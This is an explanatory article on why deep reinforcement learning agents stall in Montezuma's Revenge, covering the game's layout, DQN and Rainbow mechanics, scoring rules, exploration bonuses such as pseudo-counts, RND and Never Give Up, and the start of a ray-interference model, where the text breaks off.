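# Montezuma's Revenge as a test of exploration in deep reinforcement learning, and why agents stall at its successive stages

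## The game, the learning agents and how scores are measured

Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game that Robert Jaeger designed and Parker Brothers published in 1984. The player steers an explorer called Panama Joe through the rooms of an Aztec pyramid, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding skulls, snakes, spiders, laser gates and long falls. About thirty years later, the version for the Atari 2600 console became a standard test in deep reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The game is hard for these programs because it rarely gives points and because a player must get through its parts in order, so a program that never leaves the first room gains no experience of the second.

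These programs, which researchers call agents, get stuck either at the start of the game or after making some progress. Rainbow, a general-purpose agent from 2017, scores about zero because it almost never finds a reward to learn from. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) gave Rainbow an extra reward for reaching rarely seen screens. Its score rose to 6,600 points and stayed there with further training. Researchers have offered several explanations. The agent may fail to find new states, learning about one part of the game may damage what it knows about another, its network may slowly lose the ability to learn, or it may lack the everyday knowledge that people bring to the game. Choosing among these explanations requires some knowledge of the game's map, the learning method and the rules for reporting scores.

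### The first level

The Atari 2600 version has three levels, each with 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) mapped the rooms in rows of three, five, seven and nine, numbered from 0 at the top left to 23 at the bottom right. The player's character, Joe, starts in room 1, in the middle of the top row, and completes the level by reaching room 15, in the bottom left corner. If every wall were open, the shortest route would pass through eight rooms, including the first and last.

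The doors make the real route much longer. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that a player has to visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms, collect three of the four keys, and keep two of those keys until the third-to-last room. A player who uses too many keys early cannot finish, and finds this out only many rooms later. Some rooms are also dark unless Joe carries a torch.

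Even the first room requires a long sequence of moves, which *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists. Joe climbs down a ladder, jumps onto a pole, jumps from there to a raised platform, climbs down another ladder, walks left, jumps to avoid an enemy, climbs one more ladder and takes a golden key. The key brings the first points of the game. Joe loses one of his five lives if he has a bad fall or touches the enemy. Once he has the key, he has to go back the way he came and open one of two doors.

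Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. The joystick and its button allow 18 actions at each one, so there are 18 to the power of 70 possible sequences, or roughly 10 to the power of 88. This figure overstates the difficulty, because a great many of those sequences reach the key (Joe can pause on a ladder without penalty, for example). It still explains why pressing buttons at random so rarely gets the key.

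Joe scores points by collecting a key and by getting out of the first room. He also scores by collecting gems and killing enemies with a sword, but neither is needed to reach room 15. Because an agent can therefore raise its score without making progress, Bellemare and colleagues counted rooms as well as points. During training, they read the current room number from the console's memory, but used it only for analysis; the agent received only the screen.

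### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a state at each step of the game, chooses an action, and gets back a reward and the next state. For these agents, the state is a stack of the last four screens, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and the reward is the change in score. The agent has to learn which actions are right from the rewards alone, and a reward may arrive long after the action that produced it.

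To compare early rewards with late ones, the agent multiplies each reward by a discount, γ, once for every step of delay. The total it tries to maximise, the return, is then

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) sets the discount factor γ to 0.99, as does most work on Atari games. At that setting, a reward 70 decisions away still counts for about half its value, so discounting alone does not make the reward for the first key negligible. Discounting is a more serious problem for keys that Joe must save for the end of the level, because a reward 500 decisions away counts for less than one per cent of its value.

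The agents here are value-based. They learn an action value, Q(s, a): the return to expect after taking action a in state s and playing on from there. An agent with correct action values would only need to pick the action with the highest one. It starts with a network that outputs meaningless numbers and improves them by means of the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γ · max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

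Here r is the reward that followed the action, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and Q⁻ is an older copy of the network. The first two terms form the target, a slightly better-informed estimate of the action's value because it includes one step of real experience. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for a jump, the jump brings no points, and the best action value on the platform where Joe lands is 0.5. Then δ = 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295, and training slightly raises the prediction for the jump.

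If the agent has never received a reward, r is zero in all its experience, and a network that predicts zero everywhere fits that experience perfectly. Every δ is then zero, so the updates leave the network unchanged. No refinement of the update rule helps at that point, because the agent first needs experience that includes a reward.

The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which DeepMind published in its best-known form in 2015, applied this scheme to raw screens. It stores its last million steps in a replay buffer and, once every four decisions, trains on 32 of them chosen at random. It computes targets with the older copy of the network, the target network, which it refreshes only occasionally because otherwise each update would also shift the target. It explores with an epsilon-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest value. DQN lowers ε from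 1 to 0.1 over its first four million frames, and later agents lower it to 0.01.

Each of these devices has a drawback in a game like this one. Epsilon-greedy choice scatters single random moves among the actions the agent already prefers. With ε at 0.01, the probability of ten random actions in a row is 10 to the power of −20. Hessel and colleagues name Montezuma's Revenge as the game where the limits of epsilon-greedy choice are clear.

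For every four new steps, the agent samples 32 uniformly from the replay buffer, so it draws each stored step about eight times before the buffer discards it. An agent that happens to reach the key once in a million decisions therefore gets about eight chances to learn from that success.

The target network slows the spread of the key's value to earlier decisions. When the agent first finds the key, only the last decision before it leads to a non-zero reward. The estimated value of the decision before that one can reflect the key only after the target network is next refreshed, and so on backwards. Rainbow refreshes its target network every 32,000 frames (8,000 decisions), so carrying the key's value back over 70 decisions one at a time would take about 550,000 decisions. This is a rough upper figure, since a network also generalises between similar screens, but it helps explain why researchers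 wanted faster methods.

Rainbow collects six such improvements, which different groups had published separately.

| Addition to DQN | What it changes | Kept in Dopamine's Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | One network picks the best next action and the other rates it, which curbs overestimates | No |
| Prioritised replay | The agent replays steps with large errors more often | Yes |
| Dueling networks | Separate parts of the network estimate how good a state is and how much each action adds | No |
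| n-step returns | The target adds up the next n real rewards (three in Rainbow) before it relies on a prediction | Yes |
| Distributional learning | The network predicts a spread of possible returns in place of their average | Yes |
| Noisy networks | Adjustable random noise inside the network takes over from epsilon-greedy choice | No |

The last column matters because much later work uses a smaller Rainbow. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) released a compact set of agents for researchers to build on, including a Rainbow that keeps only prioritised replay, n-step returns and distributional learning. It keeps these three because Hessel and colleagues found them the most important when they removed the six additions one at a time across 57 games. Fedus and colleagues used the smaller version in their Rainbow experiments.

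The difference may matter little in most games, but it is relevant here because noisy networks are the only one of the six additions meant to aid exploration. The Dopamine agent uses epsilon-greedy action selection instead, with ε at 0.01. Still, the missing noise cannot explain why plain Rainbow stays near zero, since the full version does no better, with a median score of 0 over five runs in Lintunen and Machado's comparison.

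Both versions also inherit DQN's reward clipping, so any gain in score counts as 1 during learning. A key and a gem therefore give the agent the same reward, even though the game awards different points for them.

### How the game became a standard test

Researchers first used Montezuma's Revenge as one game in a large collection. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), published in a journal the following year, presented software that connects learning programs to hundreds of Atari 2600 games. The aim was to test general agents, which are programs that can learn many different games without special preparation for any of them. Professional designers had made the games to challenge people, so researchers could not shape the test to suit a favourite method. After the first trials, which used established learning and planning methods, the researchers concluded that playing Atari games in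 general was "challenging but not intractable".

DQN seemed to confirm this in 2015, when it reached superhuman scores on several of the games using the same method. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 after 200 million frames of training. Bellemare and colleagues trained DQN again the following year and got averages of 0.02 and 0.00 points under two sets of test rules, which means the agent hardly ever reached the key.

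The same group then sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. They called a game easy if local exploration, such as the epsilon-greedy rule, is enough to find a high-scoring way to play, and hard if it is not. Among the easy games, they separated out those, such as Kung-Fu Master, in which an agent can raise its score without pursuing the game's intended goal. They divided the hard games by how often rewards come. Ms. Pac-Man is hard but gives points frequently. They classed seven games as both hard and sparse in reward: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

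This taxonomy is rough, as Bellemare and colleagues say. It groups Montezuma's Revenge with Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a road, yet plain DQN averaged about 30 points on Freeway in their own results, slightly above the human reference of 29.6. Few moments in Freeway bring points, but the agent can reach them by repeatedly pressing "up". Montezuma's Revenge requires varied moves in the right order. Sparse reward alone therefore does not explain a score of zero, and the length and fragility of the path to the first reward must also matter.

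### The rules behind a score

Published scores for the game are often not comparable. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed how far evaluation methods had diverged within a few years and proposed common rules, which only part of the field has adopted.

Training time is easy to misread because some papers count frames and others count the agent's decisions, or "steps". Most agents choose an action once every four frames and repeat it in between, so the usual training run of 200 million frames contains 50 million decisions. That is about 39 days of uninterrupted play at the console's normal speed. A run of 100 million steps is twice as long. Episodes are also limited, commonly to 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, after which the game restarts even if Joe is still alive.

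The original test software is fully deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same screens. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that an agent can therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions and replaying it while ignoring the screen. Earlier studies tried to prevent this by starting each game with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. Hessel and colleagues also started some test games from positions that human players had reached, and Rainbow's median score across all games fell from 223 to 153 per cent of human level. They took the drop as a sign of how much an agent has overfitted to its own usual paths.

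Machado and colleagues recommend a remedy called sticky actions. At each frame, with a probability of 0.25, the console repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. A memorised route then fails quickly. If each of the 70 decisions on the way to the first key called for a change of action, the chance of carrying out all 70 without delay would be 0.75 to the power of 70, about two in a billion. Many delays do no harm, but a late jump over the enemy does, so an agent has to track Joe's position and correct for delays. DQN's scores fall little under this rule, whereas those of methods that exploit determinism fall a great deal. A score without sticky actions is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can play the game, especially for methods that store and repeat successful routes.

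Whether losing a life ends the training episode can make a surprisingly large difference to scores. DQN ended the episode at each lost life, so the agent was trained as if nothing after a death had any value. This often helps by teaching caution, but in Montezuma's Revenge it seems to hurt. Bellemare and colleagues tested an agent with an exploration bonus and sticky actions. It averaged 142.5 points when lost lives ended the episode and 1,127 when they did not, with best scores of 500 and 3,600. They present this finding as anecdotal, and there is reason to treat it that way, because they report the same figure, 273.7, for both conditions without sticky actions, which looks like an error. Still, an eightfold difference is hard to ignore. An agent trained to expect no reward after a death has good reason to avoid dangerous places, and in this game it has to get past them to score points.

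Studies combine these rules in different ways. Hessel and colleagues trained Rainbow without sticky actions and treated each lost life as the end of an episode. Castro and colleagues reversed both choices in their default settings, and showed that such choices can change which agent scores best. In the submarine game Seaquest, C51, a descendant of DQN, led by a wide margin under the older settings, while IQN, another descendant, led from early on under the new ones. Lintunen and Machado trained their own agent with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no signal for lost lives, then compared it with published runs of Rainbow and IQN that used none of these settings. They say the differences may favour the older agents, which is probably right for most games. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the signal for lost lives may have held the older agents back, if the result from 2016 carries over to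 them.

Scores are usually reported on a scale where random play is 0 and a human reference is 100 per cent. In this game random play scores 0 points and the human reference is 4,753, so an agent's result is its score as a percentage of 4,753. The agent that Fedus and colleagues saw stuck at 6,600 points, unable to get beyond one particular room, plays at 139 per cent of human level. "Superhuman" here means scoring more points than a certain human average, and an agent can do that while making no progress.

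The choice of average also matters, because separate runs of the same agent can end with very different scores. Over five runs, Lintunen and Machado's agent has a median score of 5,108 points, which is above the human reference, but a mean of 4,187, which is below it. They average scores over the last tenth of training. Hessel and colleagues instead tested the best version of the agent found during training, which favors an agent whose performance fluctuates.

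### Modified versions of the game

Until recently, researchers could change little about the game because the cartridge's program is closed, and altering a rule meant modifying the console's memory while the game ran. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) provides rewritten versions of 45 Atari games whose rules anyone can edit directly. Thousands of copies of a game can run at once on graphics processors, and a standard agent that learns from the screen completes 100 million steps in under an hour.

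There are 13 ready-made modifications for Montezuma's Revenge. One removes all enemies, another makes falls harmless, and a third lights up the dark rooms. Others let Joe run faster or jump higher, start him with three swords, or make the spiders jump. In principle, testing an agent in a version of the first room where nothing can kill it would show whether it had failed to find the first key because of the danger or because of the length of the route.

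Delfosse and colleagues train an agent on the normal game, test it on a changed one, and measure how much of its advantage over random play it loses. Across 15 games, agents tended to do worse after a change even when it made the game simpler, which suggests that they had learned to rely on incidental details. The measure isn't very useful for Montezuma's Revenge, because it divides by the agent's original advantage over random play, and a standard agent has almost none.

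The JAXtari version is a careful imitation of the original game. Its developers checked it against the original rules and played the two versions side by side. They report that it is as hard for standard agents as the original, but warn that small differences in timing and collisions may remain. They also ran their tests without sticky actions and ended episodes at each lost life. JAXtari scores should therefore not be compared directly with scores from the Arcade Learning Environment.

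## What benchmark scores show about sparse rewards and exploration bonuses

An agent without an exploration bonus has to find the first key by luck. This is far more likely than the 1 in 10⁸⁸ chance of making one exact sequence of moves, because many sequences work. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

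At one key per 300,000 decisions, a random player would pick up the key about 170 times in a standard run of 50 million decisions. DQN and Rainbow get fewer chances because they stop acting at random early on. When Hessel and colleagues ran Rainbow with epsilon-greedy choice in place of noisy networks, ε fell to 0.01 within about 62,500 decisions. After that, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest predicted value. If every prediction is close to zero, accidental differences between them determine which action it takes. The agent may then keep walking into a wall, and can easily do worse than a random player.

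Much longer training gets agents past the first room without any bonus. Burda and colleagues trained Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, on many parallel copies of the game. Without a bonus, it averaged 2,497 points after close to two billion frames. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained a version of R2D2, a descendant of DQN with a memory and hundreds of parallel players, for 35 billion frames, and it averaged about 2,300. These agents differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the extra 33 billion frames do not seem to have raised the score. Burda and colleagues conclude that the early scores near zero were not necessarily a failure of exploration. That seems right for the first room, where random play can reach the key and an agent with enough experience can learn from the few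 times it finds it.

### Rainbow's 384 points

Hessel and colleagues reported 384 points for Rainbow in 2017, while Lintunen and Machado report a median of 0. The emulator settings do not explain the gap, because in both sets of runs each game began with a random number of idle moves, sticky actions were left out, and the agent received a signal when it lost a life.

Hessel and colleagues reported the score of the agent's best snapshot, while Lintunen and Machado averaged scores over the last tenth of training in five runs from DQN Zoo, Google DeepMind's collection of reference agents. The mean of those runs is 39.7 points, but the median is 0, as is the average without the best and worst runs. Four of the five runs must therefore have scored almost nothing, while the fifth averaged about 198.

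The key is worth 100 points and the door out of the first room 300, so an agent that always left the first room and scored nothing more would get 400. A snapshot with 384 points probably left the room in nearly every test game. Rainbow can produce such a snapshot and still have a typical score of zero at the end of training. Differences between the two implementations may also have contributed, but the choice of snapshot alone could explain the gap.

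### Pseudo-counts

An exploration bonus gives the agent a reward to learn from before it has scored any points. The simplest version counts how often the agent has been in each state and gives a larger bonus for states with low counts. This works in a small maze, but when each distinct game screen is a state, moving a skull by one pixel creates a new state, so almost every count is zero or one.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate that similar screens share. They used a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens it has seen so far. Let p be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and p′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, a screen seen N times out of n would have probability N/n, and one more sighting would change this to (N + 1)/(n + 1). The method treats N and n as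 unknowns and requires

p = N / n  and  p′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = p (1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

Suppose p is 0.001 and p′ is 0.002. Then N = 0.001 × 0.998 / 0.001 = 0.998, equivalent to about one earlier appearance of the screen among roughly 1,000 screens. If p is 0.1 and rises only to 0.1009, N is about 100. The less familiar a screen is, the more its probability rises in proportion to its previous value.

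The bonus is proportional to 1/√N. In the 2016 experiments it was

bonus = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

A new screen earns a bonus of 0.5, half the clipped reward for a key. The bonus falls to 0.05 at a pseudo-count (N) of 1 and to 0.005 at 100. The constant 0.01 keeps it finite when N is zero. The square root comes from earlier theory for small problems, in which uncertainty about a state shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. Bellemare and colleagues also tried a bonus proportional to 1/N across 60 games. It did worse after 200 million frames, and they suspect that it falls too abruptly.

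The density model was context tree switching (CTS). It shrinks the screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey and predicts each pixel from up to four of its neighbours, using a separate small model for each position. The probability of the screen is the product of the 1,764 pixel probabilities. CTS is crude for an image model, but it learns from a single example, which is necessary for computing a pseudo-count.

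Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. A scripted player waited for 250,000 frames, pushed up for 250,000, then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, grew with further crossings, and always stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. By the end, the chicken had visited the start about 140,000 times and the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and in a different ratio. This error is tolerable because a bonus depends more on the order of the counts than on their size.

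The formula also requires that the model never assign a screen a lower probability after seeing it, because N would then be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model must learn more slowly over time, and examines whether a better density model leads to better exploration. That question matters because later researchers replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images far more accurately.

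Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to DQN with double Q-learning (Double DQN). After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had seen 15 rooms, against two for the same agent without the bonus, and it averaged 2,461 points. By 100 million frames the average was 3,439, and one run was consistently reaching 6,600. According to Burda and colleagues, several other groups matched this performance over the next two years, but none exceeded it. Fedus and colleagues later saw Rainbow-CTS, which is Rainbow with this bonus, plateau at 6,600 too.

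### Random network distillation

Instead of counting, an agent can measure novelty by trying to predict something and rewarding itself for its errors, since predictions tend to be worse in unfamiliar places. If it predicts the next screen, which is an obvious choice, anything random becomes attractive. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching a television showing static because it can never predict the next picture.

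Burda and colleagues saw this problem in Montezuma's Revenge. They trained an agent whose bonus was its error in predicting features of the next screen, and it ended up with 400 points, moving back and forth between two rooms. The cause was sticky actions, meaning that the console sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. When Joe stands near the edge of a room, the agent therefore cannot predict whether one more step will take him across. Each crossing produces a large error, and so a large bonus, however often the agent has crossed before.

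Their alternative, random network distillation (RND), asks a question with a fixed answer. It uses two networks:

- The target network has random weights that never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning.
- The predictor network trains on the agent's screens to produce the same list.

The bonus is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If the target gives (0.3, −0.1) for a screen and the predictor gives (0.1, 0.1), the bonus is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 before scaling. Training brings the predictor closer to the target on screens like those it has seen, so the bonus for them shrinks. The target's output depends only on the current screen, so an unpredictable next step no longer creates a permanent error.

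The predictor could in principle learn to copy the target everywhere, and its error would then be low even on new screens. Burda and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the lower its error was on unseen ones. In the game, the bonus jumped when Joe lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. The spike was particularly large when the agent first reached the torch, after passing through 17 rooms.

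RND averaged 8,152 points with sticky actions, above the human reference of 4,753. Most of the experiments used 128 copies of the game and 1.97 billion frames, about ten times the standard budget. The score also depended on several other changes:

- The agent kept separate value estimates for game points and for the bonus.
- Its expected bonus carried on past the end of a game, so a risky jump into an unexplored room could still be worth a lost life.
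- It used a discount factor of 0.999 for game points and 0.99 for the bonus.

Raising the discount factor for game points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score in the RND experiments. A reward 500 decisions away keeps about 61 per cent of its value at 0.999, compared with less than one per cent at 0.99. Some of RND's advantage over earlier agents may therefore come from giving more weight to distant points, although PPO with the same discount factor and no exploration bonus scored only 2,497.

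Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the RND bonus alone, with no information about the score. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In the setting that explored most, four of five runs had a best game of 6,700 points. The agents scored incidentally, because they needed keys to reach new areas behind the doors. Their scores did not stay high because picking up the same key again soon stopped being novel.

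With game points included in the reward, the best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level, because doing so requires saving two keys for the end. Any key opens any of the level's six doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the points for opening them. RND agents spent their keys early and only occasionally happened to save them. Burda and colleagues say the bonus handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object or avoid it, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long stretch of play.

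"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also reports that once an agent had collected the points it could get reliably, it often began to seek out danger, jumping back and forth over a skull or stepping between laser gates. Such moments are hard to survive, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and their exploration bonus stays high. The bonus can therefore reward behavior that doesn't lead to the next room.

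Later work identified further weaknesses in RND. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that RND depends on a suitable starting point for the random network and that its bonus disappears as the predictor learns. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistent bonuses by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution instead of using fixed values.

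### Never Give Up and its successors

A bonus that fades permanently can leave an agent stuck. If the predictor learns to predict a corridor before the agent learns to get through it reliably, the bonus no longer draws the agent back to the unexplored door at the end. Bellemare and colleagues suspected this kind of mismatch in 2016, because CTS learns much faster than DQN.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues designed Never Give Up around this problem. The agent measures novelty over two periods, the current game and the whole of training. For the current game it keeps a memory of every state since the start and compares each new state with the closest ones stored there:

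episodic bonus = 1 / (√(sum of similarities) + 0.001)

An exact match has a similarity of 1, and a state at a typical distance from its neighbours has a similarity near 0.001. Four exact matches among the neighbours bring the bonus down to about 0.5. The agent empties the memory when a new game begins, so even a room it has entered thousands of times brings a bonus again on the first visit in each game.

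The memory stores a separate network's internal descriptions of screens, and the comparison uses these instead of raw screens, where a flickering background would look new at every step. The network is trained to predict, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them, so its descriptions keep mainly what the agent can influence.

The agent uses RND to measure novelty over the whole of training. It multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 that depends on the size of the RND error relative to its recent average. As everything becomes familiar during training, this factor falls to 1, but the episodic bonus remains.

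An exploration bonus that never vanishes would keep distracting the agent from the score. Never Give Up therefore trains one network to learn 32 policies, each with its own weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. The agent explores with the higher weights, and its reported score is measured with the weight set to 0.

In Montezuma's Revenge, most of the gain came from the RND factor, which measures lifetime novelty, rather than from the new part of the method. Over 35 billion frames and three runs, R2D2 without any bonus averaged about 2,300 points. A single exploring policy with only the episodic bonus reached 3,000, and adding the RND factor raised that to 8,700. The full agent with 32 policies averaged 10,400, the same as R2D2 with a plain RND bonus. In Pitfall!, by contrast, the single policy did best without RND, averaging 15,200 points, while R2D2 with plain RND never got above zero.

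Agent57, which the same DeepMind group published later in 2020, added a controller that chooses among the policies during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes these policies as ranging from very exploratory to purely exploitative. Agent57 beat the human reference score in all 57 games of the standard Atari collection, but its 9,352 points in Montezuma's Revenge did not improve on Never Give Up's score.

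*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists scores with sticky actions for two more recent agents. MEME, the 2022 successor to Agent57, scored 9,429. BYOL-Hindsight, from 2023, scored about 14,517, a value that Mhammedi and Cohan read off a graph. BYOL-Hindsight belongs to a family of methods that reward the agent for errors in predicting a learned summary of future screens, and it adds a correction for random events.

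### The scores side by side

| Agent | Year | Average score | Frames | Test rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN with CTS pseudo-counts | 2016 | 3,439 (one run at 6,600) | 100 million | Sticky actions, no signal for lost lives |
| PPO without a bonus | 2018 | 2,497 | 1.97 billion | Sticky actions |
| PPO with RND | 2018 | 8,152 | 1.97 billion | Sticky actions |
| Rainbow-CTS | 2019 | About 5,000 | 200 million | Sticky actions, no signal for lost lives |
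| R2D2 (Retrace) without a bonus | 2020 | 2,300 | 35 billion | R2D2's protocol |
| Never Give Up | 2020 | 10,400 | 35 billion | R2D2's protocol |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 9,352 | Tens of billions | As for Never Give Up |
| MEME | 2022 | 9,429 | Not in the 2026 comparison | Sticky actions |
| BYOL-Hindsight | 2023 | About 14,517 | Not in the 2026 comparison | Sticky actions |

The table leaves out agents that learn multi-step skills or a model of the game. It also leaves out methods that can return to saved game states, and these have since reached an average score of 196,312.

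Much of the improvement in the table's scores from 2016 to 2020 coincides with longer training. The pseudo-count agent trained on 100 million frames, and Never Give Up trained on 350 times as many. More training helps even when the bonus stays the same. When Burda and colleagues trained RND on 1,024 copies of the game for 16 billion frames, it averaged 10,070 points, about as much as Never Give Up, and one run averaged 14,415. The ranking of the agents above 8,000 points is therefore weak evidence of which bonus is best.

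Three scores recur across different agents. An agent with 400 points has left the first room and collected nothing more, like the one that shuttled between two rooms. PPO and R2D2 scored around 2,500 points without a bonus, and Burda and colleagues list three other agents that reliably scored about the same without special exploration methods. None of these studies reports which room the agents stopped in. Rainbow-CTS reaches 6,600 points and fails to get beyond a particular room. RND usually gets further and runs into the problem of the saved keys.

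### One learning agent with different bonuses

A fair comparison of bonuses has to hold everything else fixed. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, did this with the smaller Rainbow from Dopamine. Every agent had 200 million frames, sticky actions and no signal for lost lives. The researchers compared five methods with ordinary epsilon-greedy choice:

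- pseudo-counts from CTS
- pseudo-counts from PixelCNN
- RND
- the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which rewards errors in predicting the next state in a learned description of the screen
- noisy networks, which involve no bonus

They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, using its final score over five runs.

Epsilon-greedy exploration scored poorly in this game, as expected. The other methods consistently reached 2,500 points and often scored higher. CTS, the oldest of the bonuses, reached about 5,000 and matched the newer ones. It scored higher than it had in 2016, which Ali Taïga and colleagues attribute mostly to Rainbow being a stronger learner than the older DQN variants. Using a more accurate density model of the game's images brought no clear advantage.

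The bonuses looked even worse in other games. On five of six hard exploration games, they did no better than epsilon-greedy exploration, which won by a wide margin on Gravitar. A method's rank in Montezuma's Revenge did not predict its rank in the other games. The researchers suggest that earlier gains in these games, which had been credited to better exploration, came from better learning agents. They also tested five games traditionally used for tuning, four of them easy to explore. CTS pseudo-counts lowered the score in all five except Seaquest, while RND and the curiosity module only matched epsilon-greedy exploration.

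The lower scores in easy games make sense because an agent with a bonus maximises a mixture of points and novelty. When points are plentiful, seeking novelty mainly distracts the agent from scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus beat epsilon-greedy exploration, but a newer bonus was not necessarily better than an older one after 200 million frames of training.

The comparison with RND is open to good objections. Ali Taïga and colleagues used only RND's bonus formula and left out the companion techniques, which they acknowledge Burda and colleagues had found critical to the final score. They expect the same techniques to help other bonuses too, but they did not test this. They also used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout, which puts any agent at a disadvantage when it has to save keys for hundreds of decisions. RND was designed for very large numbers of parallel games, and their training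 budget of 200 million frames is about a tenth of what it had in 2018.

Never Give Up, published six months later, also holds the learning agent fixed, but trains it for 35 billion frames. At that scale, adding the RND bonus raises R2D2's score from 2,300 points to 10,400. Without a CTS run of the same length, we can't tell whether that older bonus would have done equally well. The comparison does show that a bonus can make a large difference to a strong agent, even with an enormous amount of training.

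Never Give Up also partly remedies the harm that exploration bonuses do in easy games. In Pong, a single policy that always pursued novelty averaged −9.4 on a scale from −21 to 21. The version with 32 policies, playing with the bonus switched off, scored 19.6, close to the 20.9 of its base agent. In Breakout, however, the same version averaged 533 points against the base agent's 838. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that what the network learns for exploration still interferes with what it learns for the score.

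### What a score leaves unexplained

An agent's average score may not match the score of any single run. The 2016 pseudo-count agent averaged 3,439 points over five runs at 100 million frames, when one run was consistently scoring 6,600. If that run is part of the average, the other four averaged about 2,650. In that case, the agent's runs stalled at two different scores, near 2,500 and at 6,600, and the average lies between them. Burda and colleagues also observed that their own runs differed widely because of single choices, such as going left or right out of the first room.

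Similar scores can also come from agents with different problems. The best pseudo-count run reached 6,600 points while learning from both the game's rewards and its bonus. Several RND agents reached 6,700 in their best games without learning from the game's rewards. Because their training did not reward them for collecting those points, they did not keep doing so, and their scores fell again. A stronger bonus would not address the same fault in both kinds of agent.

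In some cases, agents explored well but still scored poorly. Bellemare and colleagues trained their agent on a mixture of the usual one-step targets and the total reward that followed each action. When they removed the total reward from this mixture, the agent still explored far more than one without a bonus, but its network could not maintain good value estimates and its performance quickly deteriorated. Someone looking only at the final score could easily have blamed the exploration bonus.

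Never Give Up is a second case. In most games, its policy with no weight on the bonus scored at least as well as its most exploratory one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploratory policy scored higher, even though both used the same network. To score above 16,000, an agent must enter the second level, which takes steps that earn no immediate points and sometimes can't be undone. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues conclude that the policy without the bonus could not connect those steps with the much later rewards. The table reports that policy's score, which therefore understates how far the agent had explored.

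An agent whose score stays flat at 6,600 may never find the next room, may find it but fail to learn from it, or may learn it but forget an earlier one on the way. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change one part of the agent's situation, such as where it starts or which network it uses, and see whether the score begins to rise again.

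## A mathematical model of agents that learn one thing at a time

An agent can stall while it still has plenty to learn if getting better at one part of a task makes it worse at another. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed this kind of stall in a problem small enough to solve exactly, and suggested that games with many rooms, such as Montezuma's Revenge, have a similar structure. They divide a task into components, which could be rooms, levels or opponents, and treat the agent's total performance as a sum:

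J = J₁ + J₂ + … + J_K

They argue that plateaus appear when two conditions hold at once:

- Interference: the components share parameters in one network, and changes that help one component harm another.
- Coupling: the agent generates its own training data, so it learns slowly about anything it does badly.

Either condition alone does little harm, but together they can make the agent learn the components one after another, with a plateau before each new one, even when learning them all at once would be faster. The name comes from a diagram of the model's learning paths, which looks a little like a ray (the fish).

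### Two contexts and two actions

The smallest example is a contextual bandit, a game that lasts a single move. The agent sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. Action 1 earns a point in context 1, action 2 earns a point in context 2, and the other combinations earn nothing. J₁ is the probability that the agent picks correctly in context 1, and J₂ is the same for context 2. The game has no delayed rewards and no values to estimate, so neither can cause a plateau.

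Three adjustable numbers determine what the agent does. θ₁ matters only in context 1 and θ₂ only in context 2, while θ₃ is a general preference for action 1 that applies in both:

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)  and  J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

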